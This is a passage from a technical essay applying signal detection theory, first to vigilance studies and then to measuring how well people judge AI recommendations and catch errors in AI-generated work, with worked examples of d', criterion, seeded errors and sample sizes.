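A stricter cut-off moves the whole curve towards stronger signals. Lower sensitivity makes the curve less steep, so the signal has to get much stronger before the person goes from rarely saying "yes" to nearly always saying it. Lapses lower the top of the curve, because an inattentive person misses even the most obvious signals. At strength 3, a stricter cut-off and lapses give almost the same result, so an experimenter who tested only that strength could not tell them apart.

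McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, compared psychometric curves for 99 young adults in the first and last blocks of a visual watch. They found evidence of a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses by the last block. So sensitivity can fall during a watch even after researchers allow for criterion shifts and lapses.

Later work gives stronger evidence for the change in criterion and the lapses than for the loss of sensitivity. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, a commentary on that experiment, applied the method to 553 people who had done a different attention task. Researchers had earlier reported a significant decline in sensitivity in that task, but the new analysis attributed it to lapses. An online replication, *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes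 in a vigilance task*, found decisive evidence for more lapses, strong evidence for a stricter criterion and only weak evidence for a loss of sensitivity. The published online experiment, which Gyles (2023) reported in *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate*, also does not list sensitivity among the changes.

Online participants may be more easily distracted than laboratory participants, which could explain some of the difference. The tasks also differed. These experiments do not show how often sensitivity falls in watches generally, but they make it hard to trust a drop in d' when a study did not measure lapses.

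### Tasks in which sensitivity does fall

In a 1977 analysis of different tasks, Parasuraman and Davies found that d' fell only when items arrived quickly, at least one every 2.5 seconds, and the person had to compare each item with a standard held in memory. They called tasks that require this comparison successive. In a simultaneous task, everything needed for the judgement is present at once.

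Parasuraman then tested the rule with sounds. In his successive task, people listened for a slightly louder tone in a series of tones. In the simultaneous task, they listened for a tone within a burst of noise. The sounds came 15 or 30 times a minute. People rated their confidence after every sound, so he could draw ROC curves instead of relying on a single tiny false-alarm rate. Hits and false alarms fell in all four conditions, but d' fell only in the fast successive one.

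The 1995 meta-analysis did not find such a clear division. The table gives its average effect sizes for the groups with at least seven conditions. Sensory tasks involve physical differences such as brightness or loudness, while symbolic ones involve letters, digits or words.

| Type of task | Pace | Material | Conditions | Average fall in sensitivity (effect size) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successive | Fast | Sensory | 45 | 0.72 |
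| Successive | Slow | Sensory | 15 | 0.38 |
| Simultaneous | Fast | Sensory | 30 | 0.74 |
| Simultaneous | Slow | Sensory | 7 | 0.91 |
| Simultaneous | Fast | Symbolic | 30 | 0.47 |

In successive sensory tasks, the estimated fall in sensitivity grew from almost nothing at the slowest pace to about 1.0 at the fastest, as Parasuraman's rule predicts. But the falls in simultaneous sensory tasks were at least as large and did not grow with pace. These figures probably include some false declines caused by low false-alarm rates. Klein and Feltmate recommend repeating the classification with methods that avoid them, but nobody has done so.

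Jane Mackworth and Taylor's clock experiments avoid several of these problems. Most of their conditions produced plenty of false alarms, and d' also fell when people had to choose between alternatives, a method in which a stricter cut-off cannot reduce the number of correct answers. A lapse of attention still can, because a person who misses the pause has to guess. A change in criterion alone therefore cannot explain the result, but attention could.

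*Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement* found that d' depended on how common the targets were. Its task also fits Parasuraman's description, because the images came quickly and people had to judge from memory how long each one stayed on screen. If sensitivity depends on the defect rate mainly in such tasks, that would help explain why Caruso and colleagues found no average effect in searches where the target is in view.

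An inspector who watches products pass quickly and compares each one with a remembered standard is therefore most likely to lose sensitivity during a shift. A reference sample beside the line would remove the need to remember the standard, and a slower line would allow more time for each comparison. If the inspector's attention lapses, breaks should help more than either change. In Norman Mackworth's experiments, a half-hour rest or a telephone call could restore performance, but urging people to concentrate made no difference.

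## Judging with an AI's recommendation: a 2026 experiment

Someone who works with an artificial intelligence (AI) system often sees its verdict as well as the item itself. The verdict may change how well the person tells the cases apart, how much evidence the person wants, or both. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) investigate which of these happens. They imagine two forensic analysts who correctly identify the same suspect. One has a suggested match with a high confidence score, while the other has tools for exploring the files but no suggestion. The two may have needed different amounts of evidence to reach the same answer.

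### Word puzzles with five kinds of help

Benk and Miller recruited 320 people in the UK through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants, and kept 290. Each puzzle showed 16 words, and participants judged whether a given theme was present among them. Some words were red herrings that seemed to belong to a theme. Participants solved ten training puzzles with feedback and then ten test puzzles without it.

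Benk and Miller generated the AI's answers in advance with GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, and set their accuracy at 70%. They assigned participants at random to five groups. They counted a hit when a participant detected a theme that was there. The last column gives each group's criterion compared with that of the group without AI.

| Group | Help with each puzzle | Difference in c |
|---|---|---|
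| Control | None | – |
| Recommendation | The AI's yes or no | −0.19 |
| Recommendation and explanation | The same, with reasons and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| Recommendation and exploration | The same yes or no, with tools for trying other interpretations | −0.21 |
| Exploration only | Evidence and uncertainty, but no yes or no | −0.09 (p = 0.137) |

All three groups that saw a recommendation were significantly more willing to report a theme. Neither accuracy nor d' differed significantly among the five groups. People who had only the recommendation were the fastest, at 28.9 seconds per puzzle, and people who explored without one were the slowest, at 48.5 seconds. Sensitivity rose from training to test in every group, but the criterion fell significantly only in the groups with a plain or an explained recommendation.

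Benk and Miller conclude that recommendations lower people's threshold for sufficient evidence, and that measuring accuracy alone would hide this.

### What else could lower the criterion

Copying could produce the same result without any change in how people weigh evidence. Suppose half the puzzles contain a theme, and a participant working alone reports 50% of the themes and raises false alarms on 15% of the other puzzles. The AI's rates are 70% and 30%. If the participant copies the AI on a random third of the puzzles and requires as much evidence as before on the rest, the hit rate becomes 57% and the false-alarm rate 20%. The criterion falls from +0.52 to +0.34, about as much as it did in the recommendation group, and d' hardly changes (1.04 to 1.01).

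Disappointingly, the AI's help left d' unchanged. If the AI's mistakes were unrelated to the participant's, someone who weighed its answer ideally against their own impression would reach a d' of about 1.36 and solve 75% of the puzzles, compared with 70% for the AI alone. Red herrings may have misled both the AI and the participants, which would make the possible improvement smaller.

It is also unclear whether the lower criterion was a harmful bias. If half the puzzles contain a theme and both errors are equally bad, the best criterion is 0, and the participant in the example moved towards it. A lower criterion could do real damage in the forensic setting Benk and Miller have in mind, where true matches are rare and a false accusation is serious, but the puzzles had no such stakes.

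The baseline criterion in their statistical model was +1.16, which is very strict. This may not be the control group's average, because the baseline describes a person with a value of zero on every other variable in the model. The figure may also depend on how Benk and Miller handled perfect scores, which they do not explain. If a participant finds three of five themes and raises no false alarms on the other five puzzles, the log-linear correction gives a d' of 1.59 and a criterion of +0.59, but replacing the zero false-alarm rate with 1% gives 2.58 and +1.04. Under the second rule, a single false alarm would lower the criterion by 0.74. If a quarter of the participants made one false alarm instead of none, that would account for the whole difference of 0.19.

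The log-linear correction can matter even with many more trials. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), one AI model recognised every AI-generated face in a test with 66 real photographs and over 100 generated ones. Its d' was 5.50 before the correction and 3.41 after.

With ten puzzles per phase, the estimate of one person's criterion has a standard error of about 0.4, which is larger than any of the differences in the table. Averaging over about 58 people per group removes most of this error, so the group differences are credible. The results that found no difference are harder to interpret.

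- **Sensitivity.** The differences in c have a standard error of 0.06. Sampling error in d' is twice as large as in c, because c halves the sum of two z-scores and d' takes their whole difference. Two groups could therefore differ by 0.2 in d' without the test detecting it.
- **Exploration without a recommendation.** The 95% interval for this group runs from about −0.21 to +0.03, so it includes the −0.19 of the recommendation group. If the two groups are compared directly, with the same standard error, the gap of 0.10 is not significant. Only the group with explanations clearly stands apart from it.
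- **Expertise.** Knowledge of the task predicted d' but not c, and Benk and Miller infer that experts are just as susceptible as novices. But that requires showing that the recommendation moved the criteria of both equally, which is a different test from whether knowledge predicts c. Their participants were also lay people who knew more or less about the puzzles, as they acknowledge when they call for studies of experts.

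### The same answers scored by the AI's mistakes

Benk and Miller present their work as relevant to human oversight of AI, where a person's job is to catch the system's errors. But the signal in their experiment was a theme in the puzzle, and finding themes is a different ability from catching errors. To measure how well people catch errors, the signal has to be "the AI is wrong" and the positive response has to be rejecting the AI's answer. Every answer to a puzzle can be scored both ways.

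| Puzzle | AI's answer | If the participant answers "present" | If the participant answers "absent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theme | "Present" (right) | Theme: hit. AI's error: correct acceptance | Theme: miss. AI's error: false alarm |
| Theme | "Absent" (wrong) | Theme: hit. AI's error: hit | Theme: miss. AI's error: miss |
| No theme | "Present" (wrong) | Theme: false alarm. AI's error: miss | Theme: correct "no". AI's error: hit |
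| No theme | "Absent" (right) | Theme: false alarm. AI's error: false alarm | Theme: correct "no". AI's error: correct acceptance |

Two participants can score the same at detecting themes and very differently at detecting the AI's errors. Suppose there are 200 puzzles, half with a theme, and the AI is right on 70 of each hundred. The Solver ignores the AI and answers "present" on 60 of the puzzles with a theme and 30 of those without. The Follower relies on the AI and has the same totals. On puzzles with a theme, the Follower answers "present" on 56 of the 70 where the AI does and 4 of the 30 where it doesn't. On puzzles without one, the Follower answers "present" on 20 of the 30 where the AI does and 10 of the 70 where it doesn't.

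| | Solver | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Themes reported | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Absent themes reported | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| d' and c for themes | 0.78, +0.14 | 0.78, +0.14 |
| AI's wrong answers rejected | 39 of 60 (65%) | 14 of 60 (23%) |
| AI's right answers rejected | 49 of 140 (35%) | 24 of 140 (17%) |
| d' and c for the AI's errors | 0.77, 0 | 0.22, +0.84 |

Both get 130 puzzles right. The Follower would be a poor safeguard, but this would not show up in the accuracy or in the d' and c for themes. Benk and Miller's averages therefore cannot be rescored, since rescoring requires matching each participant's answers with GPT-4's.

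It would also give rough results, because GPT-4 was wrong on only about three puzzles in ten. After the log-linear correction, rejecting one more of those three wrong answers raises a person's d' by at least 0.6. A larger experiment would need many more wrong answers per person, or it could report only group averages.

The control group would be useful in this rescoring because an analyst could count how often its members disagreed with GPT-4's answers without having seen them. In the simulation reported in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors who saw a wrong AI suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), compared with 19 of 47 (40%) for doctors who could not see the suggestion. The difference was not statistically significant. The cases that mislead the AI also mislead doctors, so most of the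 agreement with its mistakes may have had nothing to do with relying on it.

### Programmers and radiologists

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) reports both of the rates that Benk and Miller's design leaves out. In the experiment, 86 Python programmers assessed assertions written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true at that point in the program. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident in both cases.

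With "the AI is wrong" as the signal, the hit rate is 49% and the false-alarm rate is 26%, which gives a d' of 0.62 and a criterion of +0.33. The programmers leaned towards accepting, but they would have gained little by correcting this. At a neutral criterion they would have caught 62% of the incorrect assertions and rejected 38% of the correct ones. To catch 80%, they would have had to reject 59% of the correct ones.

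The experiment's main statistical result is that the odds of judging a correct assertion accurately were 2.94 times the odds for an incorrect one. This ratio measures response bias. It would be 1 for people with a neutral criterion, however well they spotted errors. The evidence that the programmers were poor judges is their low d', which is probably a slight underestimate because it was calculated from pooled rates.

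An older experiment gives the same two rates for radiologists, grouped by experience. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with category suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The hit rate below is the share of mammograms with wrong suggestions that the readers rated correctly, and the false-alarm rate is the share with correct suggestions that they rated incorrectly. The values of d' and c are again calculated from the published percentages with the standard formulas.

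| Readers | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% | −0.02 | +0.84 |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% | 0.21 | +0.78 |
| Very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% | 0.81 | +0.52 |

The inexperienced radiologists were as likely to depart from a right suggestion as to correct a wrong one. Very experienced radiologists did much better, mostly because their d' was higher. They were also less reluctant to overrule the AI, which is some evidence against Benk and Miller's view that expertise does not affect the criterion, although the two experiments define the signal differently.

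These hit rates are probably too low, so the inexperienced readers' true d' could be above zero. Mammograms fall into several categories, and a reader could reject a wrong suggestion but choose another wrong category, which counts as a miss in the table. The false-alarm rates don't have this problem, because anyone who gave a wrong rating after a correct suggestion must have rejected the suggestion.

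### People who already disagree with the AI

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed over 41,000 decisions that people made with an AI's advice, drawn from ten datasets. Four datasets were medical, two on skin cancer and two on lesions found during colonoscopy. The others included deepfake videos, news headlines and hotel reviews. The AI systems were right in 77% of cases.

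Berger and colleagues looked at the cases where a person's own judgement differed from the AI's, about a third of the total. People adopted the AI's answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Following a framework by Langer and colleagues, Berger and colleagues treat correct advice as the signal and accepting it as the hit, which gives a hit rate of 34% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. If "the AI is wrong" is the signal instead, the hit rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 66%. d' is 0.43 either way. The criterion changes from +0.63 to −0.63, but both values mean that people who disagree with the AI tend to overrule it.

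They may still miss most of its errors. The AI was wrong in about 23 cases out of 100, and people disagreed with it in only 13 of those. In the other 10, they had made the same mistake. Berger and colleagues assume that people keep an answer the AI confirms. On that assumption, people rejected about 10 of the 23 wrong answers (45%) and about 14 of the 77 right ones (18%). Over all cases, d' is about 0.8 and the criterion is +0.52, so the same people now look reluctant to reject. Anyone who reports a reviewer's criterion has to say whether it covers every case or only the disagreements.

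Berger and colleagues compared this arrangement with another, in which a person and the AI decide independently and a second person settles any disagreement without seeing the AI's advice. The second arrangement was more accurate in all ten sets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. They argue that this is because people who receive advice cannot tell right advice from wrong well enough, and also take too little of it.

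The averages support the second part of this explanation. In disagreements, the second person rejected 47% of the AI's wrong answers and 29% of its right ones. This gives a d' of 0.48, hardly more than the 0.43 for people with advice, but a criterion of +0.31, compared with their −0.63. Since the AI was right in about 21 of every 34 disagreements, leaning towards its answer helped. The second person settled 62% of the disagreements correctly, and people with advice only 52%. But always accepting the AI's answer would also have been right in 62%, so neither arrangement added much skill in settling disagreements. Better discrimination would still help, as Berger and colleagues say, but it doesn't explain why one arrangement beat the other. These figures are averages over very different tasks and might not hold in each of them.

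### When only the misses are known

Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) summarises a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four drafts contained errors. Between 13 and 15 doctors failed to deal adequately with each error, so the hit rate was 25% to 35%. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that 19 of the doctors sent at least one reply containing an error.

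These figures are alarming for patients, but without a false-alarm rate we can't tell whether the doctors failed to recognise the errors or hesitated to intervene. With a hit rate of 30%, d' would be 0 if the doctors also needlessly corrected 30% of the sound drafts, and about 1.5 if they needlessly corrected 2%.

Doctors in the simulation sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited, but 65–75% went out with the error inadequately addressed, so they edited about three in ten without adequately fixing the error. Counting every edit as a hit would have overestimated the hit rate by about 30 percentage points. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests language models as overseers of other AI output, addresses this by recording a "right-reason hit" only when the overseer names the rule that the error broke.

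*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot experiment with mostly nurses, also measured trust. Participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, but on average they trusted these less than the correct ones, which suggests they had some sense of which were wrong. Signal detection theory would explain this by a lenient cut-off that let doubtful recommendations through, but confirming that requires knowing what share of the correct recommendations participants rejected.

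Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, measured both kinds of error in people checking AI-written plans and the drafts based on them. They placed one known error in each of three tasks and none in two others. Before giving a final verdict, some of the 214 participants had to identify an assumption behind a step of the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step failed, some did both, and some did neither.

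The group that only identified assumptions missed the fewest errors and rejected the fewest sound plans. Lower rates of both misses and false alarms mean a higher d'. But the only statistically significant difference was in misses, between this group and the group that considered failures. This group did not differ significantly from the unprompted group in either rate.

A further analysis, which allowed for repeated answers from the same person, reverses two results from the simple averages. In it, the assumptions group is the least accurate, and the tasks with errors are easier than those without. Both reversals would follow if that analysis had coded inaccurate answers as accurate, but Ghosh and colleagues do not mention this.

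The tasks make d' hard to estimate. One of the two error-free tasks was a warm-up with a 45-word library notice, while two of the three drafts with errors ran to more than 500 words. False alarms therefore came partly from much easier material than the hits did. Someone who accepts the short notice but misses a flaw in a long report may judge notices well and reports poorly, and a d' calculated from both tasks would not measure their sensitivity on either kind of document.

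## Scoring a person who reviews machine-generated work

Laws and ethical guidelines around the world call for people to oversee AI systems in high-risk settings. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2025), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose treating this oversight as error detection. The signal is then an error in the system's output, whereas in Benk and Miller's experiment it was a theme in a puzzle.

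Langer and colleagues also count unfair outputs as errors, so someone has to choose a standard of fairness before scoring a reviewer. A hiring system that rejects equal shares of men and women meets one standard, but may break another if the men and women who applied were not equally qualified. The same flag could then be a hit under one standard and a false alarm under the other. Researchers have often speculated about whether people differ in their ability to recognise discrimination or in their readiness to see it. Jakob's *Detecting Gender Discrimination* (2026) takes a first step towards measuring the two separately.

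Langer, Baum and Schlicker expect features of the task, the system and the person to affect both sensitivity and response bias. The experiments on inspectors and on people given AI advice suggest examples of each.

| | Likely to change sensitivity | Likely to change the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Pace, and whether the reviewer has to compare outputs with a remembered standard | How common errors are, and what each kind of mistake costs |
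| System | Notice of the kind of fault to expect | A recommendation shown before the reviewer decides |
| Person | Knowledge of what counts as a fault | Private stakes, and habits from earlier work |

Some influences belong in both columns, as experience did for the radiologists who read mammograms with AI suggestions.

A company or regulator that wants to know how well a reviewer performs has to test the reviewer. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe the difficulty of balancing simple checklists, which may not work, against empirical tests, which take a lot of resources. A checklist can show that a bank employs someone with the power to overrule its system, but not how often that person catches a mistake. Manufacturers already have guidance on such tests in British Standard BS 5701-4:2003, which covers the performance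 of people who accept or reject items and applies signal detection theory to inspectors in its Annex A. The same steps work for reviewers of AI output, with a few changes.

### Deciding what to count

The analyst first decides what one item is, what counts as an error in it, and what counts as a flag. An item might be an email, a code change or a paragraph of a report. The analyst has to decide how serious a fault must be to count as an error, because ignoring a misplaced comma in a medical letter should not count as a miss. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* uses grading to study oversight. In that setting, a teacher can accept, revise or override the AI's grade, so the analyst has to decide beforehand whether a revision counts as a flag.

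The size of the item affects the score. *A dynamic backrest may help accommodate trunk movement* (2026), an experiment on office chairs, had people proofread and treated every word as an item. Suppose a reader checks a text of 1,000 words in 50 sentences, with 20 misspelled words, each in a different sentence. The reader corrects 16 of them and changes one correct word in a sentence that had no mistakes. Scored by word, the false-alarm rate is 1 in 980 and d' is 3.93. Scored by sentence, the rate is 1 in 30 and d' is 2.68. d' values are therefore comparable only when the items are the same size.

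Reviewers are more likely to flag an output that contains several errors. If a reviewer has a 50% chance of noticing any one error, the chance of flagging an output with three errors is 88%. A reviewer who happened to receive outputs with more errors would therefore look more sensitive. The simplest solution is to put exactly one known error in each faulty test output. Where that is impossible, the analyst can calculate the hit rate separately for outputs with one error, two errors and so on.

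### Seeding errors

To calculate both rates, the analyst needs outputs already known to be clean or faulty. Experts can verify clean outputs by checking them independently and discarding any on which they disagree. Faulty outputs are scarcer. If 5% of an AI system's outputs contain errors, a sample of 200 will include only about ten. Airports solve this problem with threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag, and the screener learns after the decision that the weapon was not real. A company can do the same by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the outputs its reviewers check every day.

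Some of the flags on the remaining outputs are correct, because some of those outputs contain real errors. Suppose a reviewer as good as Inspector A, who catches 80% of faulty items and rejects 5% of good ones, checks 1,000 unseeded outputs, of which 50 are faulty. The reviewer flags 40 faulty outputs and about 48 clean ones. An analyst who assumed all 1,000 were clean would calculate a false-alarm rate of 8.8% and a d' of 2.20 instead of 2.49. Experts can correct most of this underestimate by checking only the 88 flagged outputs. They would find 40 faulty, leaving 48 false alarms among the other 960 outputs, a rate of 5%. The ten errors the reviewer missed are still among the 960, but they barely change the rate.

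Seeded errors raise the proportion of faulty items among the outputs a reviewer sees. If 50 seeded errors join 950 outputs with a real error rate of 2%, that proportion rises to 6.9%, and with equal costs the best beta falls from 49 to 13.5. A reviewer who responds to the change will flag items more readily than in an ordinary week, as people did after the target-rich blocks in Wolfe's baggage experiment. A manager may welcome that, but the measured criterion will then differ from the one the reviewer used before seeding began.

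Seeded errors may also be easier to find than real ones. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes planting two kinds of bug in code for AI reviewers to find. Some were textbook errors, such as a loop that runs one time too many. Others broke a convention that the code did not mention, such as by calculating an insurance premium on a fixed 365-day year where the industry counts the actual days. Detection of these bugs ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how obscure the convention was.

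The mix of seeded errors can therefore change the measured d'. Suppose a reviewer catches 95% of slips and 30% of broken conventions, and raises false alarms on 5% of clean outputs. If real errors are half slips and half broken conventions, the reviewer catches 62.5% of them, and d' is 1.96. If nine-tenths of the seeds are slips, because slips are easy to invent, the test gives a hit rate of 88.5% and a d' of 2.85. Errors that earlier reviewers caught also make poor seeds, because they tend to be easier to catch. Errors that got past review and came to light through complaints are better. The analyst should report the hit rate for each type of error.

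Reviewers may behave differently when they know they are being tested. Embrey's bubble-chamber scanners seemed to become stricter, but reviewers of AI output might instead flag anything doubtful, because a missed seed counts against them and an unnecessary flag may not. Hiding the seeds among ordinary work reduces the problem, and the company can still tell its reviewers that seeds exist. It can also compare the time reviewers spend on each output, and the share of unseeded outputs they flag, before and after the seeding starts. A jump in either would show that the test has changed how they work. Someone must also remove every seed after the reviewer's decision, or an invented drug dose that the reviewer missed could reach a patient.

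### A worked score and its margin of error

Reviewers should rate each output on a scale, say from "certainly faulty" to "certainly sound", as well as accepting or flagging it. The ratings let the analyst check s, the slope of the z-ROC. If it is not close to 1, the analyst can replace d' with dₐ:

dₐ = √[2 / (1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s z(F)]

*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, gives this formula with s multiplying z(H) instead of z(F). That version is correct only if s is the reciprocal of the slope. For the earlier inspector with unequal spreads (slope 0.625, hit rate 50%, false-alarm rate 2.3%), using the slope as s in that version gives 2.40 instead of 1.50.

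Suppose the slope is close to 1, and a reviewer flags 80 of 100 faulty outputs and 5 of 100 clean ones. These are Inspector A's rates, so d' is 2.49 (2.43 with the log-linear correction) and c is +0.40. But Inspector A's figures were true long-run rates, while the reviewer's come from one test of 200 outputs, and another 200 would give different rates.

The standard error of a proportion such as H is the square root of H(1 − H)/n, where n is the number of items. Converting H to a z-score stretches this error, because in the tail of a normal curve a small change in area corresponds to a long distance along the axis. The stretching factor is one divided by φ, the height of the normal curve at that z-score. The errors in H and F are independent, so their squares add:

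SE(d') = √{ H(1 − H) / [n₁ φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) / [n₂ φ(z(F))²] }

Here n₁ is the number of faulty outputs and n₂ the number of clean ones. For our reviewer, φ is 0.280 for the hit rate and 0.103 for the false-alarm rate. The two terms are 0.020 and 0.045, and the square root of their sum gives a standard error of 0.26 for d'. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, or about 0.5, so the true d' plausibly lies between 2.0 and 3.0. The standard error of c is half as large, which gives an interval from +0.15 to +0.65.

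About two-thirds of the uncertainty in d' comes from the clean outputs, where the reviewer made only five false alarms. With three, d' would have been 2.72, and with eight, 2.25. The formula is also an approximation that works badly when either rate is close to 0 or 1, and it assumes that the 200 decisions are independent. If twenty errors are planted in the same long document, a reviewer who skims it will miss many of them together, so those twenty decisions are not independent.

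To compare two reviewers, square their standard errors, add them and take the square root. A reviewer with Inspector C's rates, who flags 80 of 100 faulty outputs and 20 of 100 clean ones, has a d' of 1.68 with a standard error of 0.20. The difference between the two reviewers is 0.80 and its standard error is 0.33, so it is statistically significant. But if the reviewers really differed by this much, a test of this size would reach significance only about 70% of the time. To raise that to 80%, the number of outputs of each kind has to be

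n = 7.84 × (v₁ + v₂) / D²

where D is the true difference in d' and v₁ and v₂ are the reviewers' squared standard errors multiplied by the number of outputs of each kind. (The constant is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, for a test at the 5% level.) In the lower two rows of the table, both reviewers have a criterion of +0.40.

| d' of the two reviewers | Difference | Faulty outputs needed for each reviewer, with as many clean ones |
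|---|---|---|
| 2.49 and 1.68 | 0.80 | about 130 |
| 2.49 and 1.99 | 0.50 | about 360 |
| 2.49 and 2.24 | 0.25 | about 1,500 |

A company that tests each reviewer on 20 faulty and 20 clean outputs gets a margin of error of about 1.1. Such a test might identify someone who barely reads the outputs, but it is too imprecise to rank competent reviewers. Giving the reviewers the same outputs usually helps somewhat, because an unusually hard set then affects all of them.

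Small tests are tempting because faulty outputs take effort to prepare. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) compared four versions of an AI code-review system on the same eight cases with planted defects. Kwon used a sign test, which counts the cases where one version beats the other. Five wins and no losses gives a p-value of 0.0625, so at least six of the eight cases had to differ, all in the same direction, to reach significance. Kwon concluded that the design could not have shown an effect, and did not claim there was none.

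### Comparing the criterion with the best one

The measured c is meaningful only when compared with the best c for the reviewer's real work. If 5% of real outputs are faulty and correct decisions cost nothing, the payoff formula gives the criteria below for the reviewer in the example. The last two columns show the cost of checking 1,000 outputs, where a false alarm costs 1.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best c | Cost at the reviewer's c (+0.40) | Cost at the best c |
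|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.18 | 58 | 31 |
| 10 | +0.26 | 148 | 144 |
| 50 | −0.39 | 548 | 315 |

If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the reviewer's response bias is about right, and the gap between +0.40 and +0.26 is well within the margin of error. If a miss costs 50 times as much, the reviewer is far too reluctant to flag, and explaining the consequences of misses might save more than any training. Determining which row applies requires estimating these costs.

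Half of the test outputs were faulty, compared with one in twenty at work, and a reviewer who notices this has good reason to flag more readily in the test. The test is a good way to measure d', which should not depend on the proportion of faulty outputs, but it may misrepresent c. It is better to measure c on live work with a few seeded faults. With 50 faulty outputs among 1,000, and the same hit and false-alarm rates, the standard error of c is only about 0.11, slightly smaller than in the test of 200.

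### What approval and revert rates leave out

Companies already record how often reviewers approve AI-written work and how often somebody has to undo it later. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses unusually complete records of this kind from a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague can review before they are merged into the product.

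Output per developer had roughly doubled by April 2026, when about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to about 84% of pull requests. The merge rate fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that reverted earlier ones declined slightly.

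He et al. point out that the merge rate is a poor guide to quality once review has become lenient or automated, so it is weak evidence that review became thinner without becoming worse. They put more weight on what happened after merging. Within one or two weeks of merging an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature there. They take all this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

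A company cannot tell how good its reviewers are from the approval rate and the revert rate, even together. The next table shows three imaginary reviewers who check 1,000 changes each.

| Reviewer | Faulty changes received | H | F | d' | c | Changes approved | Faulty changes approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As sensitive as Inspector A | 50 | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | +0.40 | 91% | 10 |
| As sensitive as Inspector C | 25 | 60% | 7.5% | 1.68 | +0.60 | 91% | 10 |
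| Sends changes back at random | 11 | 9% | 9% | 0 | +1.36 | 91% | 10 |

All three reviewers approve the same share of changes and let the same number of faulty ones through. If developers later notice and revert half of those faulty changes, the revert rates also match. The reviewers look alike because the programmers sent them code of different quality, and the company's records do not include the incoming error rate. If a team's AI tools improve while its reviewers stop paying attention, its figures could stay the same.

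A fall in coverage can also reduce the share of faulty changes that people catch, even if no reviewer becomes less skilled or more lenient. Suppose people catch 80% of the faulty changes they review, and faulty changes are as likely as others to get a human review. The fall in coverage from 89% to 68% would then cut the share of faulty changes that people catch from 71% to 54%. Automated reviewers may have caught some of the rest. The silent approvals, which stayed at about half of all pull requests, are ambiguous too, because a reviewer who reads a sound change carefully and finds nothing wrong also leaves no comment.

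Re-examining a sample of the approved changes and a sample of those sent back would resolve much of this. Auditors could then calculate H and F with the formulas that Drury and Addison used at the glassworks. They should take separate samples of the changes that a human commented on, those that a human approved silently and those that no human saw. The results would show whether human reviewers were missing faults or never seeing the changes that contained them.

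However, auditors need to check a large sample of the approved pile. The first reviewer in the table approves about 912 changes, of which 10 are faulty. If auditors check 200 of them, they will find two faulty changes on average, but there is an 8% chance that they find none and estimate the hit rate at 100%. Finding one gives an estimate of 90%, and finding four gives 69%. When real errors are rare, measuring H with seeded errors takes less work, and the audit is then most useful for finding out which kinds of real error the seeded ones should resemble.

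### Flags for the wrong reason and doubtful answer keys

A reviewer can flag a faulty output for a reason unrelated to its fault. The chair experiment counted a misspelled word as a hit even when the reader "corrected" it to the wrong word. That is reasonable for measuring whether people notice misspellings, but if the question is whether the final text is correct, the word should count as a miss.

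An analyst could count a hit only when the reviewer names the real fault, which *Beyond Accuracy* records as a "right-reason hit". If nothing else changes, d' is no longer a fair measure, because hits must meet a condition that false alarms do not. A reviewer who flags 30% of everything at random and names the right fault in 3 of 100 faulty outputs would have a hit rate of 3%, a false-alarm rate of 30% and a d' of −1.36, which would suggest a systematic preference for faulty work. It is better to calculate d' from the flags and report separately what share of the hits named the real fault. In *Beyond Accuracy*, 98% of hits did, so the AI reviewers had found the planted errors and were not just flagging everything.

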